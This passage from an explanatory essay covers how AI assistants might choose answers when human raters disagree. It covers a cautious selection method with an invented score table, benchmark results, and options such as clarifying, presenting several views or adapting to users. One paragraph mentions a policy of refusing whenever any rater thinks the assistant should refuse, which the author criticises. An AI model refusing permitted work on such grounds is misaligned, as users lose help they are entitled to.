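Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the trained model as it is. The assistant writes several candidate responses, and the method chooses among them using several satisfaction scores for each. It replaces the average with a more cautious value:

V = −(1/β) × ln(average of exp(−β × score))

A larger β gives the lowest scores more weight. This β is a different setting from the drift penalty in training. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for three responses to the question about the father's keys.

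| Response | Scores | Average | V with β = 0.1 | V with β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, leave him the keys for now | Six 9s, four 3s | 6.6 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| B, take the keys today | Six 3s, four 9s | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| D, daylight driving only | Ten 6s | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A cautious setting selects D, which nobody loves or hates, while a less cautious one still selects A. One version of the method finds the responses whose V is close to the best, then selects the least disputed of them.

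People gave the responses this version chose for prompts from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, an average score of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for the responses with the highest estimated reward. The raters also disagreed less about its choices. The gain was larger on the most disputed fifth of prompts. Zou and colleagues report it as 0.72 points in one table and 1.04 in another, perhaps because they selected that fifth differently.

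The cautious rule probably raised the average by avoiding responses that had received a high score by mistake. If the estimated averages had been correct, no other rule could have beaten picking the response with the highest one, so the estimates must have been wrong fairly often. Avoiding these errors is useful, but it is different from respecting a minority's values.

Several people can't score every response while a user waits, so Zou and colleagues estimate disagreement by rewording each response slightly and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. This works better than one might expect, since 64 of the 100 prompts it marked as most disputed were also among the 100 that divided people most. But it can't show who disagrees or why, and the score may change because the reward model rates certain phrasing lower, not because people's values clash. A cautious rule may also lead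 to bland answers. "Daylight only" wins in the table because I assigned it ten 6s, and a doctor might consider it the worst advice of the three if the father has dementia.

### What an assistant can do with a real split

These methods leave open how the assistant should answer when it knows that people disagree. Following the majority pleases the most people on any one question, but the same minority may be overruled every time. Varying the answers in proportion to the votes means that some reflect the minority view, but it makes the assistant inconsistent. A brother and sister who ask separately about their father could receive opposite advice without knowing that it was chosen by chance.

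Asking a question works well when the disagreement comes from a missing fact. The answer to "Does he often get lost, or was the road closed?" would settle some of the disagreement about the father, but not how much risk to strangers is acceptable. Developers who want assistants to ask may also have to change their tests. When Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge score responses to vague requests, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

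Presenting several views is honest about the disagreement and leaves the decision to the user. It suits questions people want to think through, but it makes answers longer, and length is the most common source of disagreement. It can also become a way to avoid saying anything useful. In the driving case, both responses recommend an assessment, so the assistant can firmly recommend an assessment and present several views only on what to do until then.

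Adapting to the user is the obvious solution for matters of taste. People can get short or long answers as they prefer, without affecting anyone else. The argument for adapting is much weaker in the case of the father's keys. The user is his son or daughter, but the consequences fall on the father and strangers on the road, who are not in the conversation. An assistant that adapted fully to the user would give a worried daughter Response B and a relaxed son Response A, even though the danger to everyone else is the same.

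A published rule makes the choice consistent and lets people object to it, but its details matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks the assistant should refuse. Under that policy, the assistant's behavior would depend on how many people the developer asked. If one person in ten thinks it should refuse a request, a panel of four will include such a person 34% of the time, and a panel of 100 almost always will.

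OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization and human agency. Within limits the company sets, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of that. This gives users and critics something definite to dispute, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the values when they conflict. In the driving case, harm minimization seems to favor B and human agency seems to favor A, at least if the agency in question is the father's.

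### When one answer for everyone is defensible

The clearest case is a question of fact. If four in ten annotators believe a false claim about a drug, the assistant shouldn't repeat it to 40% of users or present it as one of two respectable views. The reliability-weighted method is reasonable here, provided the builders have checked that the question has one answer.

A single answer is also defensible when a mistake could seriously harm people who have no say in the conversation. A developer may decide that an assistant will never help anyone disable a reactor's safety systems, no matter how many annotators would allow it. The same goes for decisions that have to treat people alike, such as which posts a platform removes, because a user whose post is removed has a fair complaint if an identical post stays up.

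In these cases the developer should still publish the reason and keep the dissenting votes. A six-to-four majority is a poor reason by itself, since a different panel might split five to five.

For most other disagreements, convenience is not a good enough reason to settle on a single answer. Developers can let users choose the length, format and technical level, and can let the assistant offer more than one view on questions of religion or politics.

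The driving case falls between these groups. Strangers could die, which is an argument for one cautious rule, but the risk is uncertain and taking away the father's keys would harm him. A sensible assistant would ask why he got lost, urge an assessment within days, and advise against driving if he shows any sign of confusion. If the cause remains unclear, it could explain that some families would stop him driving until the assessment and others would not, and describe the risks of each choice. Some of the ten annotators might still prefer A or B to this answer, and the builders would have to ask them to find out.
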